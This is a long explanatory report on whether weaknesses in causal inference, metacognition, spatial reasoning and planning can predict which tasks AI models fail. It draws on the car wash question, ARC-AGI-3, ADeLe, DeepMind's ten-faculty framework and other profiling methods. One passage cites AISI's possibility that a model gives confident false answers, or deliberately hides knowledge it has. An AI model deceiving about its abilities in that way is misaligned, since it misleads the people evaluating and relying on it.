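# Predicting AI capability gaps from weaknesses in causal reasoning, self-knowledge, spatial reasoning and planning

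## What is a capability gap, and what does it mean to predict one?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models are good at some tasks and bad at others, and the line between the two rarely falls where people expect. Researchers have begun to ask whether this unevenness is regular enough that someone could measure a model's weaknesses and predict which other tasks it will get wrong, and for how many years. The subject reached a wide public in February 2026, when a question spread across social media asking whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chatbots in the original post recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

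Within days Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, had put the question to models from most of the large developers. On a single try, 42 of the 53 chose walking. Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times. Five were right every time, 33 were never right, and 15 were right some of the time. Nearly all the wrong answers argued that 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel. Some of the right answers had equally poor reasoning. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, first chose driving because walking burns calories and growing food pollutes. On the ten repeats it gave the same argument but concluded "walk". Of 10,000 people given the question with the same two options, 71.5% chose driving, a higher rate than 46 of the 53 models achieved.

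The previous summer, The Indian Express reported, systems from Google and OpenAI had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the best school mathematicians. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, called this mixture *jagged intelligence*, meaning that one model does hard tasks well and easy-looking tasks badly. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces the term to a post of 25 July 2024, in which Karpathy's example was a model that could not tell whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. A 2023 paper on a field experiment with office workers had already used "jagged technological frontier" for a similar idea. R&D World took two newer examples from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, a yearly survey of the field. A Google model earned 35 of 42 points at the olympiad, while the best model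 on a test of reading analogue clocks got 50.1% right, against 90.1% for people.

### Models, harnesses and benchmarks

A *language model* is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, that computes how likely each word is to come next in a text. As Melanie Mitchell describes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, developers train one by having it predict the next word throughout a vast body of text, while a separate program adjusts the weights to make the true next word more probable. Further training on conversations, and on human judgements of its answers, turns the network into a chatbot. A *multimodal model* takes in images, sound or video as well as text. A *reasoning model* is a language model that developers have also rewarded for reaching right answers to problems, so that it writes out its working before it replies.

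IBM scientist Chris Hay argued in the company's article *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* that the models failing the car wash question were mostly small ones, or ones with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Wunderlich's results only partly support this. Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, was right twice in ten tries, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which Google built to be quick and cheap, was right every time.

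An *agent* is a model running in a loop where it acts, for instance by running code or clicking on a web page, sees the result and acts again. Its *harness* is the software around the model, which provides its tools, memory, standing instructions and rules for retrying. Any claim about what a model cannot do depends heavily on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small game-like puzzles without instructions, which ARC Prize (2026), a non-profit research lab, released on 25 March 2026. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public puzzles with the official harness. The same model scored 38.3% when it could keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next and condense its history when that grew long.

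ARC-AGI-3 is a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A *human baseline* is the score that people get on the same tasks, and it depends heavily on which people are chosen and what is counted. ARC Prize announced its puzzles with a human score of 100%. OpenAI calculated from logs of the human games that the average tester scored 48%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored far below the announced figure under either harness, but ten points below the average tester under the better one.

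Mitchell describes other weaknesses of benchmarks. A model's training data may have included the questions, or similar ones, so that a good score reflects memory more than skill. A model may also be right for a bad reason. Mitchell's example is a 2018 network that classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately, partly because photographs of malignant lesions tended to include a ruler.

### What counts as a gap

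A *capability gap* is a kind of task on which a model performs clearly worse than a stated reference, usually educated adults, under stated test conditions. This definition is narrower than the way people often use the term.

"Worse than a stated reference" calls for a scale. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose one at Google DeepMind. They subtract the human average on a task from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, which measures how widely people's own scores spread:

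z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a hard mathematics competition it scored 13.2, while the human competitors, themselves experts, averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5. That puts the model about two standard deviations above the human average (z = 1.99). On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual pattern puzzles, it scored 41%, while people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8, so z is −1.02, which is a gap. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, closed that gap by scoring 75% on the same puzzles, for a z of 0.47. Two benchmarks are far too few to profile a model, and Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only to show the method. The method is still useful because it expresses "bad at" as a number and makes clear that the number would change with a different group of people.

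A capability gap covers a kind of task, so one wrong answer is not enough to show one. A failure on the car wash question could be an accident of wording. To find out, Li and colleagues wrote 142 everyday scenarios in which an obvious cue points one way and an unstated requirement points the other, and tested 14 models on them. The models averaged 84.2% overall. On scenarios like the car wash question, where some object has to be present at the destination, they averaged 61.5%, compared with 82% to 93% on the other types. The weakness therefore extended beyond the one question to a kind of task.

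The same researchers then showed that a gap can seem to close when it has not. A model may answer "drive" because it has registered where the car must be, or because it generally leans towards driving. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of scenarios in which a small edit removes the requirement. The car-wash question, for example, is paired with a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card, for which walking is fine. They tested ten models in their July 2026 versions. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the cautious option every time the requirement applied, but also 18% of the time when it did not. Human raters made that mistake 10% of the time, though the same ratings had helped to select the scenarios, which favours the raters. All ten models applied an absent requirement more often than they missed a real one. They also still made the original error. Asked whether to walk across the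 street to have new tyres put on a car, they chose driving only 46% of the time on average. These models all predate GPT-6 Astra, and newer ones may well do better on the tyre question, but a higher score on car-wash questions alone would not show that the gap had closed.

### Forecasts across tasks and forecasts over time

A *gap-based forecast* starts from a measured weakness and predicts what AI will fail at, or how long it will keep failing. The two predictions need separate evidence.

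A *forecast across tasks* predicts which untested tasks an existing model will fail. Microsoft's *ADeLe* is an example. Its developers rate each task from 0 to 5 on how much it demands of each of 18 abilities, then run a model on many rated tasks and record, for each ability, the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time. To predict whether the model will succeed at a new task, they compare the task's demands with those levels. For GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, both released in 2024, the method predicted success or failure correctly about 88% of the time. Such a forecast can be wrong even if the measurements are good, because a weakness found on some tasks may not carry over to the new one.

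A *forecast over time* estimates when later models will close a present gap. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) scored GPT-5 at 57% on a list of ten abilities, where 100% represents a well-educated adult. They judged that most of the areas where it lost points still needed ordinary engineering, but that continuing to learn after training needed a breakthrough. From this, Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

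This sort of forecast depends on the pace of research, which no test of a present model measures. When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, the best AI score was under 1%. ARC Prize had expected that even a model able to solve the puzzles would need many more moves than a person, and that this would continue to separate AI from people. By the end of that year, GPT-6 Astra had used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. R&D World reported that it scored 99.9%, though with a harness made for OpenAI's models. In March, the gap was still a sound basis for predicting what AI agents would fail at that month.

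### Four abilities, and the failures they should cause

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten mental abilities. Causal reasoning, self-knowledge, spatial reasoning and planning come up repeatedly as weaknesses of AI models. If each of these four is really one ability, it should affect performance on tasks that look nothing alike.

*Causal inference* is working out what an action would change, as distinct from what merely occurs together. For example, a model might be asked whether a hospital should stop using a drug, given its records. The hospital gave the drug to 100 patients, of whom 33 died, and withheld it from another 100, of whom 18 died. Of the treated patients, 80 were severely ill, and 32 of those died. Of the untreated patients, 20 were severely ill, and 10 of those died. Unless the groups differ in some further way, the drug helps,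 because the death rate was lower with it among both the severely ill (40% against 50%) and the mildly ill (5% against 10%). More treated patients died overall because more of them were severely ill. A model weak in causal inference can be expected to report the records accurately but recommend stopping the drug, and to make the same kind of mistake with sales figures or a fault in a computer network.

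*Metacognition* is monitoring one's own knowledge and thinking and adjusting in response. Its most measurable part is *calibration*, or how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. A sample task is to give the birthday of a little-known village mayor, with a percentage for how sure the answer is. A good reply is a low percentage or an admission of ignorance. A weak model is likely to invent a precise date and state 95% confidence. In longer work, it is likely to continue with a wrong approach because nothing prompts it to check.

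*Spatial reasoning* is inferring the positions, shapes, movements and physical relations of objects from text, images or video. For example, suppose someone faces north, turns right and walks three blocks, turns right again and walks two, then turns right once more and walks three. The starting point is now two blocks away, on the walker's right. A model that is weak at spatial reasoning should misread floor plans and diagrams and write assembly instructions that put a part on backwards, even when it can state every relevant rule of geometry.

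*Long-horizon planning* is choosing, carrying out and revising a long series of dependent steps towards a goal. Suppose a family's lease ends on the 30th, the day it gets the keys to a new home. The new school wants proof of address before it enrols a child, and the removal firm needs two weeks' notice. If the landlord then delays the keys by five days, the family has to work out which other steps must change. A model weak in planning should be able to do each step on its own but still fail the whole task, and fail more often as the number of steps grows. A model that gets each step right 99 times in 100 and never corrects a mistake will finish a hundred-step job about 37% of the time. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), planning of actions ranks among the weakest of eight abilities across the systems tested, and language among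 the strongest.

Researchers disagree about whether failures follow from missing abilities in this way. Mitchell thinks AI's jagged abilities lack the regularity a forecaster needs, because skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things in people but not in AI. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that surprising deficits do trace back to particular missing abilities, including metacognition, and that our intuitions about AI mislead us because we assume it has those abilities.

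The car wash failure is hard to diagnose. One could call it a failure of planning (the plan ignores what it needs), of spatial reasoning (where is the car?) or of metacognition (no check before answering), and each label implies a different list of other tasks to worry about. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) supports another reading. Its 1,145 questions each hide an impossible premise among numbers, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and even the best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap only 54.8% of the time. This isn't an everyday rate, because the questions were selected for being ones that models got wrong. When models that had failed were asked again without the surrounding task, they often produced the missing piece of common sense. This suggests that they could supply the relevant fact, but the numbers led them to calculate instead.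 If so, the gap to predict is trouble with any question that offers a tempting figure to work with, whichever of the four abilities the question seems to be about.

### Two measures

Tests of calibration usually report the *expected calibration error*, the average distance between stated confidence and accuracy. To compute it, evaluators group answers by stated confidence, take the absolute difference between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group, and average these differences, weighting each group by its size. If a model gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and gets 70 right, then gives 100 answers at 60% confidence and gets 60 right, the groups are off by 0.20 and 0, and the expected calibration error is 0.10. The choice of groups matters because a group that mixes overconfident and underconfident answers can have an error of 0.

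*AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a predictor gives scores of 0.9 and 0.6 to two tasks that the model passes, and 0.7 and 0.2 to two that it fails. The success has the higher score in three of the four possible pairings of a success with a failure, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC can be used for both a model's confidence in its own answers and an outside forecaster's predictions about the model.

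Calibration error and AUROC can't replace each other. A model that gets 70% of its answers right and gives each one 70% confidence has a calibration error of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. Its confidence matches its overall accuracy but doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. Accuracy alone can be similarly misleading. If a model passes 85% of tasks, a forecaster who always predicts a pass will be right 85% of the time without learning anything about where the model fails.

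## How are a model's weaknesses mapped?

To map a model's weaknesses, most researchers take a list of abilities from psychology, write tests for each one and compare the model's results with people's. This produces an *ability profile*, an estimate of the model's level on each ability.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most complete method for mapping a model's weaknesses in March 2026. They wanted to measure progress towards *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly, AI that can match people across the whole range of mental work.

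### From a list of abilities to a profile

Their list has ten entries, which they call faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions, which keep behaviour directed at a goal and include planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of the basic eight. An appendix splits every faculty into smaller abilities. Metacognition, for example, includes what a system knows about its own limits, how well it monitors its work, and whether it acts on what it notices. Monitoring includes calibration and spotting one's own errors.

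The next step is to test each ability with tasks that isolate it, which is hard. For example, a planning puzzle presented as a drawing also tests vision, so a low score could mean poor planning or poor vision. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing each ability in several formats, because a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores by itself. They also recommend including some tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI, and others that are challenging for people too. The questions should stay private, to keep them out of training data, and an outside party should audit both the tasks and the results.

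People then take the same tests, with the same instructions, answer format and tools. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Tools can change what a test measures. If a model can search the web during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches. Burnell and colleagues would still assess the whole system, including the harness, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and users never use the model on its own. They accept that a model will then seem more capable with a better harness, much as a person does with a calculator.

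The model's score then becomes a percentile among the human scores. Suppose 1,000 adults and a model attempt the same 40 planning problems. If the model solves 22 and 310 of the adults solve fewer, the model is at the 31st percentile for planning. When several tests measure the same faculty, the simplest method is to combine their scores directly. A more careful method, *item response theory*, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker at the same time.

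The last step is to estimate how far off the model's percentile could be. If the same model solves 27 of the 40 problems on a second run, its percentile may jump, and Burnell and colleagues note that repeated runs of complex tasks can differ greatly. Poorly worded or repetitive questions add another kind of error. The most serious problem is a test that fails to isolate the faculty it is meant to measure, because rerunning it would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong thing.

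Burnell and colleagues illustrate the result with three hypothetical systems. The first falls below the human median on at least one of the ten faculties, and they expect it to struggle in some real settings. The second beats the median on all ten. The third reaches the 99th percentile on all ten, so it can match almost anyone in the sample. They chose the 99th percentile over the best human score because the margin of error on a maximum is hard to estimate.

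The paper doesn't profile a real model, partly because many of the tests did not exist. When Google announced the framework, it said tests were most lacking for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, and Burnell and colleagues opened a contest with $200,000 in prizes for designing such tests. These faculties include two of the four abilities in this report, metacognition and planning.

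Burnell and colleagues predict that a system with a serious weakness in any of the framework's ten faculties will probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. They expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long jobs with many steps, and one with poor social understanding to do badly in complicated dealings with people. These are sensible guesses, but the general claim is very hard to refute because it leaves open which tasks the system will fail and how many. Burnell and colleagues have theoretical reasons to think each faculty matters, but they concede that researchers still need to demonstrate the connection with practical work. They also think anyone deploying a system should test it on the actual job.

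### A single number for unevenness

Morris and colleagues, whose z-scores express a model's distance from the human average, go on to condense a profile into a *jaggedness index*. They first cap each z-score, for instance at 3 in either direction, so that one enormous superhuman result cannot swamp the rest. The index is the standard deviation of the capped scores:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ]

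N is the number of tasks, zᵢ is the model's score on task i, and z̄ is the average of those scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 in visual reasoning, which gives an average of 0.49 and an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.29 and 0.47, which gives an average of 1.38 and an index of 0.91. The newer model was therefore stronger and more even, at least on these two tests.

An index of 0 means only that the model is equally far above or below people on everything, so a uniformly very weak model would also score 0. The index is a reasonable way to track whether successive models are becoming more even, but it doesn't help predict which tasks a model will fail, because it doesn't show where the model is weak.

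### Points, levels and expert opinion

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists the abilities on which Khoja and Hiscott scored GPT-5 at 57%. It defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The ten abilities, each worth ten points, come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that underlies most major individually administered intelligence tests. The assessor checks by hand whether the AI can do a set of tasks, many of them simple, and uses the best available benchmarks where they help.

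| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

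The scores for individual abilities are more informative than the totals. GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, and an average lets a high score in one make up for a low score in the other. Equal weighting is a choice that favours breadth, and no measurement shows that speed matters as much to general intelligence as reasoning does. Some forecasters have nonetheless used the total to predict when AGI will arrive, though Hendrycks and colleagues say that the score does not directly predict automation or economic effects. The scores are also old, and in August 2026 the framework's website still listed only these two models.

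The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, measures AI capabilities in levels, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues use points. Its AI Capability Indicators consist of nine scales, covering language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotics. Each scale has five levels, and the specialists who wrote them describe each level mainly by the tasks an AI could handle. On the metacognition scale, level 2 includes doing someone's weekly shopping on a budget and asking the customer only when in doubt. Level 4 includes filling in paperwork and working out whether an attachment is missing.

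Placing AI on these scales takes a lot of judgement. For vision, the OECD's specialists sampled 120 applications and collected opinions on 32 component skills from the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT. They found that some systems performed robustly at level 3, but none did above it. For metacognition, they put GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at levels 2 to 3. Those models are now outdated, and the OECD calls the whole set a beta version, so the ratings poorly reflect AI in late 2026. The level descriptions are less dated because most of them concern tasks.

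The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked experts what still prevented AI from automating most mental work. AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025) groups their answers under six headings: tasks whose results are hard to check, tasks that take people a long time, messy environments, reliability, adaptability and original insight. The full report, *Understanding AI Trajectories* by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, also draws on published research and a workshop, and describes the position as of September 2025. AISI chose mostly experts who expected larger language models to be enough for AGI, because it wanted to study what might hold back AGI in the fairly near future. It warns that they don't represent the whole range of expert opinion.

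These headings describe what work requires, so they are closer to real jobs than a list of mental faculties is. They also go out of date quickly. When AISI published its summary, people still did better than AI on tasks longer than a few hours. By August 2026, according to *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Anthropic's Mythos could complete half of the test tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours.

Unlike the other lists, AISI's raises the possibility that a model gives confident false answers because its training rewarded sounding sure, or even because it is being deliberately deceptive. In that case the model would have the knowledge it seemed to lack, and a forecaster who recorded a missing ability would be wrong about both the cause and the likely remedy.

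The newest of these lists, *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, August 2026), sorts weaknesses that recur in the research literature into five groups: keeping a stable internal state, pursuing goals independently, self-monitoring, interacting with an environment, and learning. It focuses particularly on failures that build up over long periods, such as when a model retrieves a new fact but doesn't revise the beliefs it affects. The survey is useful for finding research on a weakness, but it gives no scores. The researchers ran no tests and compared no models with people, so it cannot show how large any gap is today.

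### What developers choose to test

A map of a model's weaknesses can only cover abilities that have been tested, and AI companies choose most of the tests that the public hears about. *Cognitive Dark Matter*, by Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, sorts the benchmarks that three companies published with new models in late 2025. It uses three tiers of ability, adapted from an existing classification. Tier 1 holds abilities that AI has largely mastered, such as language comprehension. Tier 2 holds those with partial progress, including planning, logical reasoning and spatial mapping. Tier 3 holds those that AI researchers have rarely explored, including self-reflection, cognitive flexibility (changing approach when the rules change) and reasoning about other people's minds.

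The launch documents for Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 contained 37 different benchmarks. Mineault and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label each one by the highest tier it tests, and repeated the labeling 50 times to check that it was stable. For nearly all the benchmarks, the highest tier was tier 2. The two clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles require a model to discover unfamiliar rules, and τ²-bench, in which a model has to cooperate with customers who need support. Neither mainly tests whether a model knows its own limits.

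This result follows partly from how the tiers are defined. Tier 1 is based on how well AI performs and tier 3 on how little an ability has been studied, so one would expect few tier 3 benchmarks. AI could even turn out to be strong at a rarely tested ability. Mineault and colleagues also make the separate argument that AI is weak at these abilities because training data seldom captures them. The survey does show that those launch documents contain a lot of information about coding and reasoning and very little about self-knowledge.

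Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released on 24 November 2026, fills some of this gap for current models. Oran Kelly, one of the researchers behind the ten-faculty framework, wrote the announcement. The exam has 544 elementary questions covering 20 basic capabilities, in 136 families of four similar questions (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). DeepMind keeps 432 of the questions private. It tested 18 models, and the best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to get all four versions of a question right over repeated attempts, those five averaged 85.6%. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

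Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong attempts, although only 58% of the questions included an image. Misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31%, and miscounted objects for 23%. These results are perhaps the closest thing to a map of late-2026 models' weaknesses, and they clearly show problems with spatial reasoning. They fall short of the DeepMind recipe in one important way, because Rojas reports scores as the share of questions passed, not as positions among human test-takers.

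### Where the four abilities fall

None of these lists has the four abilities of causal inference, metacognition, spatial reasoning and long-horizon planning as four separate entries.

| Framework | Causal inference | Metacognition | Spatial reasoning | Long-horizon planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | Small item within problem solving | A faculty of its own, including calibration | Split between perception, memory, executive functions and problem solving | Planning, within executive functions |
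| Hendrycks and colleagues | No entry | No entry; invented facts count against memory retrieval | Within visual processing and working memory | Planning, within on-the-spot reasoning |
| OECD | Counterfactual thinking, within problem solving | A scale shared with critical thinking | Within problem solving and vision | Scheduling within problem solving; managing long tasks at the top of the metacognition scale |
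| AISI | No heading | Overconfidence, within reliability | No heading | A heading for tasks that take people a long time |
| Akinrele and colleagues | No group | Self-monitoring and control | No group | Within goal-directed autonomy |
| *Cognitive Dark Matter* | No entry | Self-reflection, tier 3 | Spatial mapping, tier 2 | Planning, tier 2 |

Metacognition is covered best. The DeepMind framework splits spatial reasoning across several abilities. Finding an object in a picture counts as perception, remembering where it was as memory, rotating it mentally as working memory, and reasoning about how it moves as problem solving. A model could be weak at all four tasks and still have no low score labelled "spatial". Planning appears in almost every framework, but usually as the ability to devise a sequence of steps, which is only the first part of long-horizon planning.

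None of the six frameworks has a separate category for causal inference. The closest is what Burnell and colleagues call causal problem solving, which covers all reasoning about cause and effect. Hendrycks and colleagues include a question about what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, but they reasonably file it under general knowledge, since a model can answer it from memory. Neither entry isolates the skill needed for the hospital records described earlier, so a model could have a good profile under any of these frameworks and still recommend stopping the drug.

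### Do human categories fit machines?

This approach assumes that categories of human ability also apply to AI models, and there is good reason to doubt that. Psychologists arrived at the Cattell-Horn-Carroll list largely through *factor analysis*, a statistical method that groups together tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. The groups therefore describe how people differ from one another, and a century of such evidence cannot show that AI models' strengths and weaknesses fall into the same groups.

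Hendrycks and colleagues argue that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, so any test of whether AI has matched it must start from human abilities. This seems to justify their definition, but the argument is less useful to a forecaster, who needs categories that group a model's failures by which ones tend to occur together, whether or not those categories resemble human ones.

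Burnell and colleagues reply more modestly that their faculties describe what a system can accomplish and leave open how it does so. They think some human abilities will probably prove irrelevant to machines, and that machines will probably have abilities missing from the list. They have already had to add a category for taking in text directly, which no test designed for people would have needed. People take in written language through sight or touch, whereas a language model receives text cut into chunks, and Burnell and colleagues link the flaws in that process to models' trouble with spelling.

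Morris and colleagues warn of an "anthropomorphization trap", in which evaluators look only for human-like strengths and miss others. They consider two alternatives. The first is to profile models by practical skills such as writing and coding, which users understand more easily. But existing catalogues of work skills are unwieldy (a European one lists about 14,000), and any short selection from them is somewhat arbitrary. The second is to profile models by what people use them for, but that record always trails the technology and changes with the economy.

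The OECD's metacognition scale rates how much self-monitoring a task requires, without referring to people or AI. Its designers looked at how models performed at each level only after rating the tasks. Microsoft's ADeLe also starts from what tasks demand. With ratings like these, researchers don't have to settle whether a machine thinks as a person does. They can check directly whether a model that fails one task with heavy planning demands also fails other such tasks.

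## Can a map of weaknesses predict which new tasks a model will fail?

People who decide which jobs to give a chatbot are predicting how it will do on new tasks, usually from a few answers they have seen. Most of the evidence on how well people do this concerns models from 2023 and 2024, and it suggests they do it poorly. Their accuracy is a baseline that predictions from a measured profile of a model's weaknesses should beat.

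### How people guess

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies the *human generalization function*, which is how people who have seen a model answer one question revise their estimate of whether it will answer another correctly. People recruited online estimated how likely an unnamed model was to get a question right, then saw how the model had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard benchmarks. People rarely changed their estimate when the two questions were picked at random, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's estimates. They collected 18,972 examples.

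People generalise in a predictable way. After training on these examples, BERT could predict whether a person would change their estimate with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a predictor that used only whether the earlier answer was right. BERT's predictions also suggest that people react more to mistakes, since the average predicted chance of a changed estimate was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

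Vafa and colleagues tested whether people's expectations were accurate by using BERT as a stand-in for human judgement and comparing its estimates with the actual results of eight models. When trusting a wrong answer counted as heavily as doubting a right one, GPT-4 matched expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. When trusting a wrong answer counted 99 times as heavily, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, though all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392. These low scores matter more than the change in ranking. With that penalty, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and 0.38 implies that people would have given the model roughly a 60% chance of getting them right.

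Vafa and colleagues explain how a better model can be worse to rely on. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not simpler single-variable calculus. B is at least as good as A on every question. But someone who sees B solve a hard calculus problem may well use it for all their mathematics, and will then get more wrong answers than someone who uses A only for arithmetic. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) also concludes that a model can be very good on average and still hard to use productively if its users can't tell where it is reliable.

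*Human Learning about AI Performance* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found that people expect AI to struggle with whatever people find difficult, although ChatGPT's results on mathematics questions did not follow human difficulty. In Nicholas Carlini's online forecasting challenge, people predicted GPT-4's performance only slightly better than chance. Knowing a model's strong subjects doesn't help much either. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that models' performance at estimating probabilities without any training examples varied widely, even between tasks built from the same dataset.

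People predict model performance better in some settings. *SciPredict* (2026) tested whether models could predict the results of scientific experiments. The models were more accurate on the predictions that human experts rated easier and more feasible, but the models' own confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones. One likely reason the experts did better is that they judged each question directly, while participants in the 2024 study had to extrapolate from a single answer to something else.

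### Rating what a task demands

ADeLe (annotated demand levels) also starts by rating the question, but it uses 18 separate ratings instead of one overall judgement of difficulty. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a 2025 preprint by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, describes the method in full. Nature published a version in 2026. Microsoft's summary of that version lists the same 18 scales and 15 models as the preprint, but also mentions gains by GPT-5, which is newer than any model in the preprint. The detailed figures below come from the preprint.

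Eleven of the scales cover mental abilities, such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds. Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to the formal sciences. The last two cover other sources of difficulty. *Atypicality* is how unusual the question is, which matters because a model may have memorised a common one. *Volume* reflects how long a competent person would need. A question made up of ten simple sums, all of which must be right, is easier to fail than a single sum but takes no more skill.

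Each scale has a written *rubric* describing levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 (very high, including anything beyond), with three examples for each level. A story that tests whether the reader understands Sally's false belief about where her marble is may rate 4 on understanding minds and 0 on quantitative reasoning. To make the scales comparable, Zhou and colleagues aimed for levels at which roughly one person in 10^(level − 1) could answer correctly, or about one in ten at level 2 and one in ten thousand at level 5. A task's ratings on all the scales make up its *demand profile*.

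GPT-4o rated each of the collection's 16,108 questions on every scale, giving 289,944 ratings. The questions come from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. To check the ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 50 questions for each scale, with three people on each question, and then settled their larger disagreements by discussion. On an index where 0.7 counts as good agreement, the researchers averaged 0.83 with one another, and GPT-4o averaged 0.86 with their final ratings. This shows that the rubrics are clear enough to apply consistently, but not that the ratings are correct. No independent standard exists for checking that, so the ratings have to be judged by whether they predict anything.

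### From results to an ability profile

Zhou and colleagues profile a model by running it on the whole collection and measuring, for each scale, how its success rate falls as the demand rises. Most questions make several demands at once, so a failure on a question that needs both logic and medical knowledge could come from either. To separate the demands, the researchers count a question towards a scale only if it rates no higher on any other scale. For example, one question rates 2 on identifying relevant information and no higher on anything else, so it counts towards that ability. A medical case with the same rating does not count, because it rates 5 on knowledge of applied science.

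They then fit an S-shaped curve to the success rates:

P(success at level l) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − l)))

Here θ is the model's ability on that scale and a measures how sharply success falls as demand rises. When l = θ, the formula gives a success rate of 50%, which is the rate ADeLe uses to define ability. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. If a were 1, it would succeed on about 79% of level 3 questions and 33% of level 5 questions.

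An average score depends on which questions the test includes. Llama-3.1-405B got 62% of the natural science questions right. If the hardest ones appeared 500 times each, its score would drop below 40%, but its ability level would stay at 4.3. This helps explain why studies disagree about whether AI can reason. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another because the second is much more demanding.

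The profiles of strong models are partly extrapolated. The best models in the study still succeeded fairly often at level 5, so some of their abilities are estimated to be above 5, beyond the hardest questions in the collection. To fit the curves, the researchers assume that success falls to zero at an imaginary level 20. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, already passed 84% of the questions, which suggests that the collection is too easy to profile the best models of late 2026 precisely. Zhou and colleagues propose adding harder questions and a further set of rubrics that divides the top level into levels 5 to 10.

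### Predicting single questions

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the idea with a simplified case of four abilities. A model has abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2), and a new question requires (0, 4, 1, 0). The model meets or exceeds every requirement except the second, where it has 2 and needs 4, so the forecast is failure. The forecast would change with a model that has more of the second ability or a version of the question that needs less of it.

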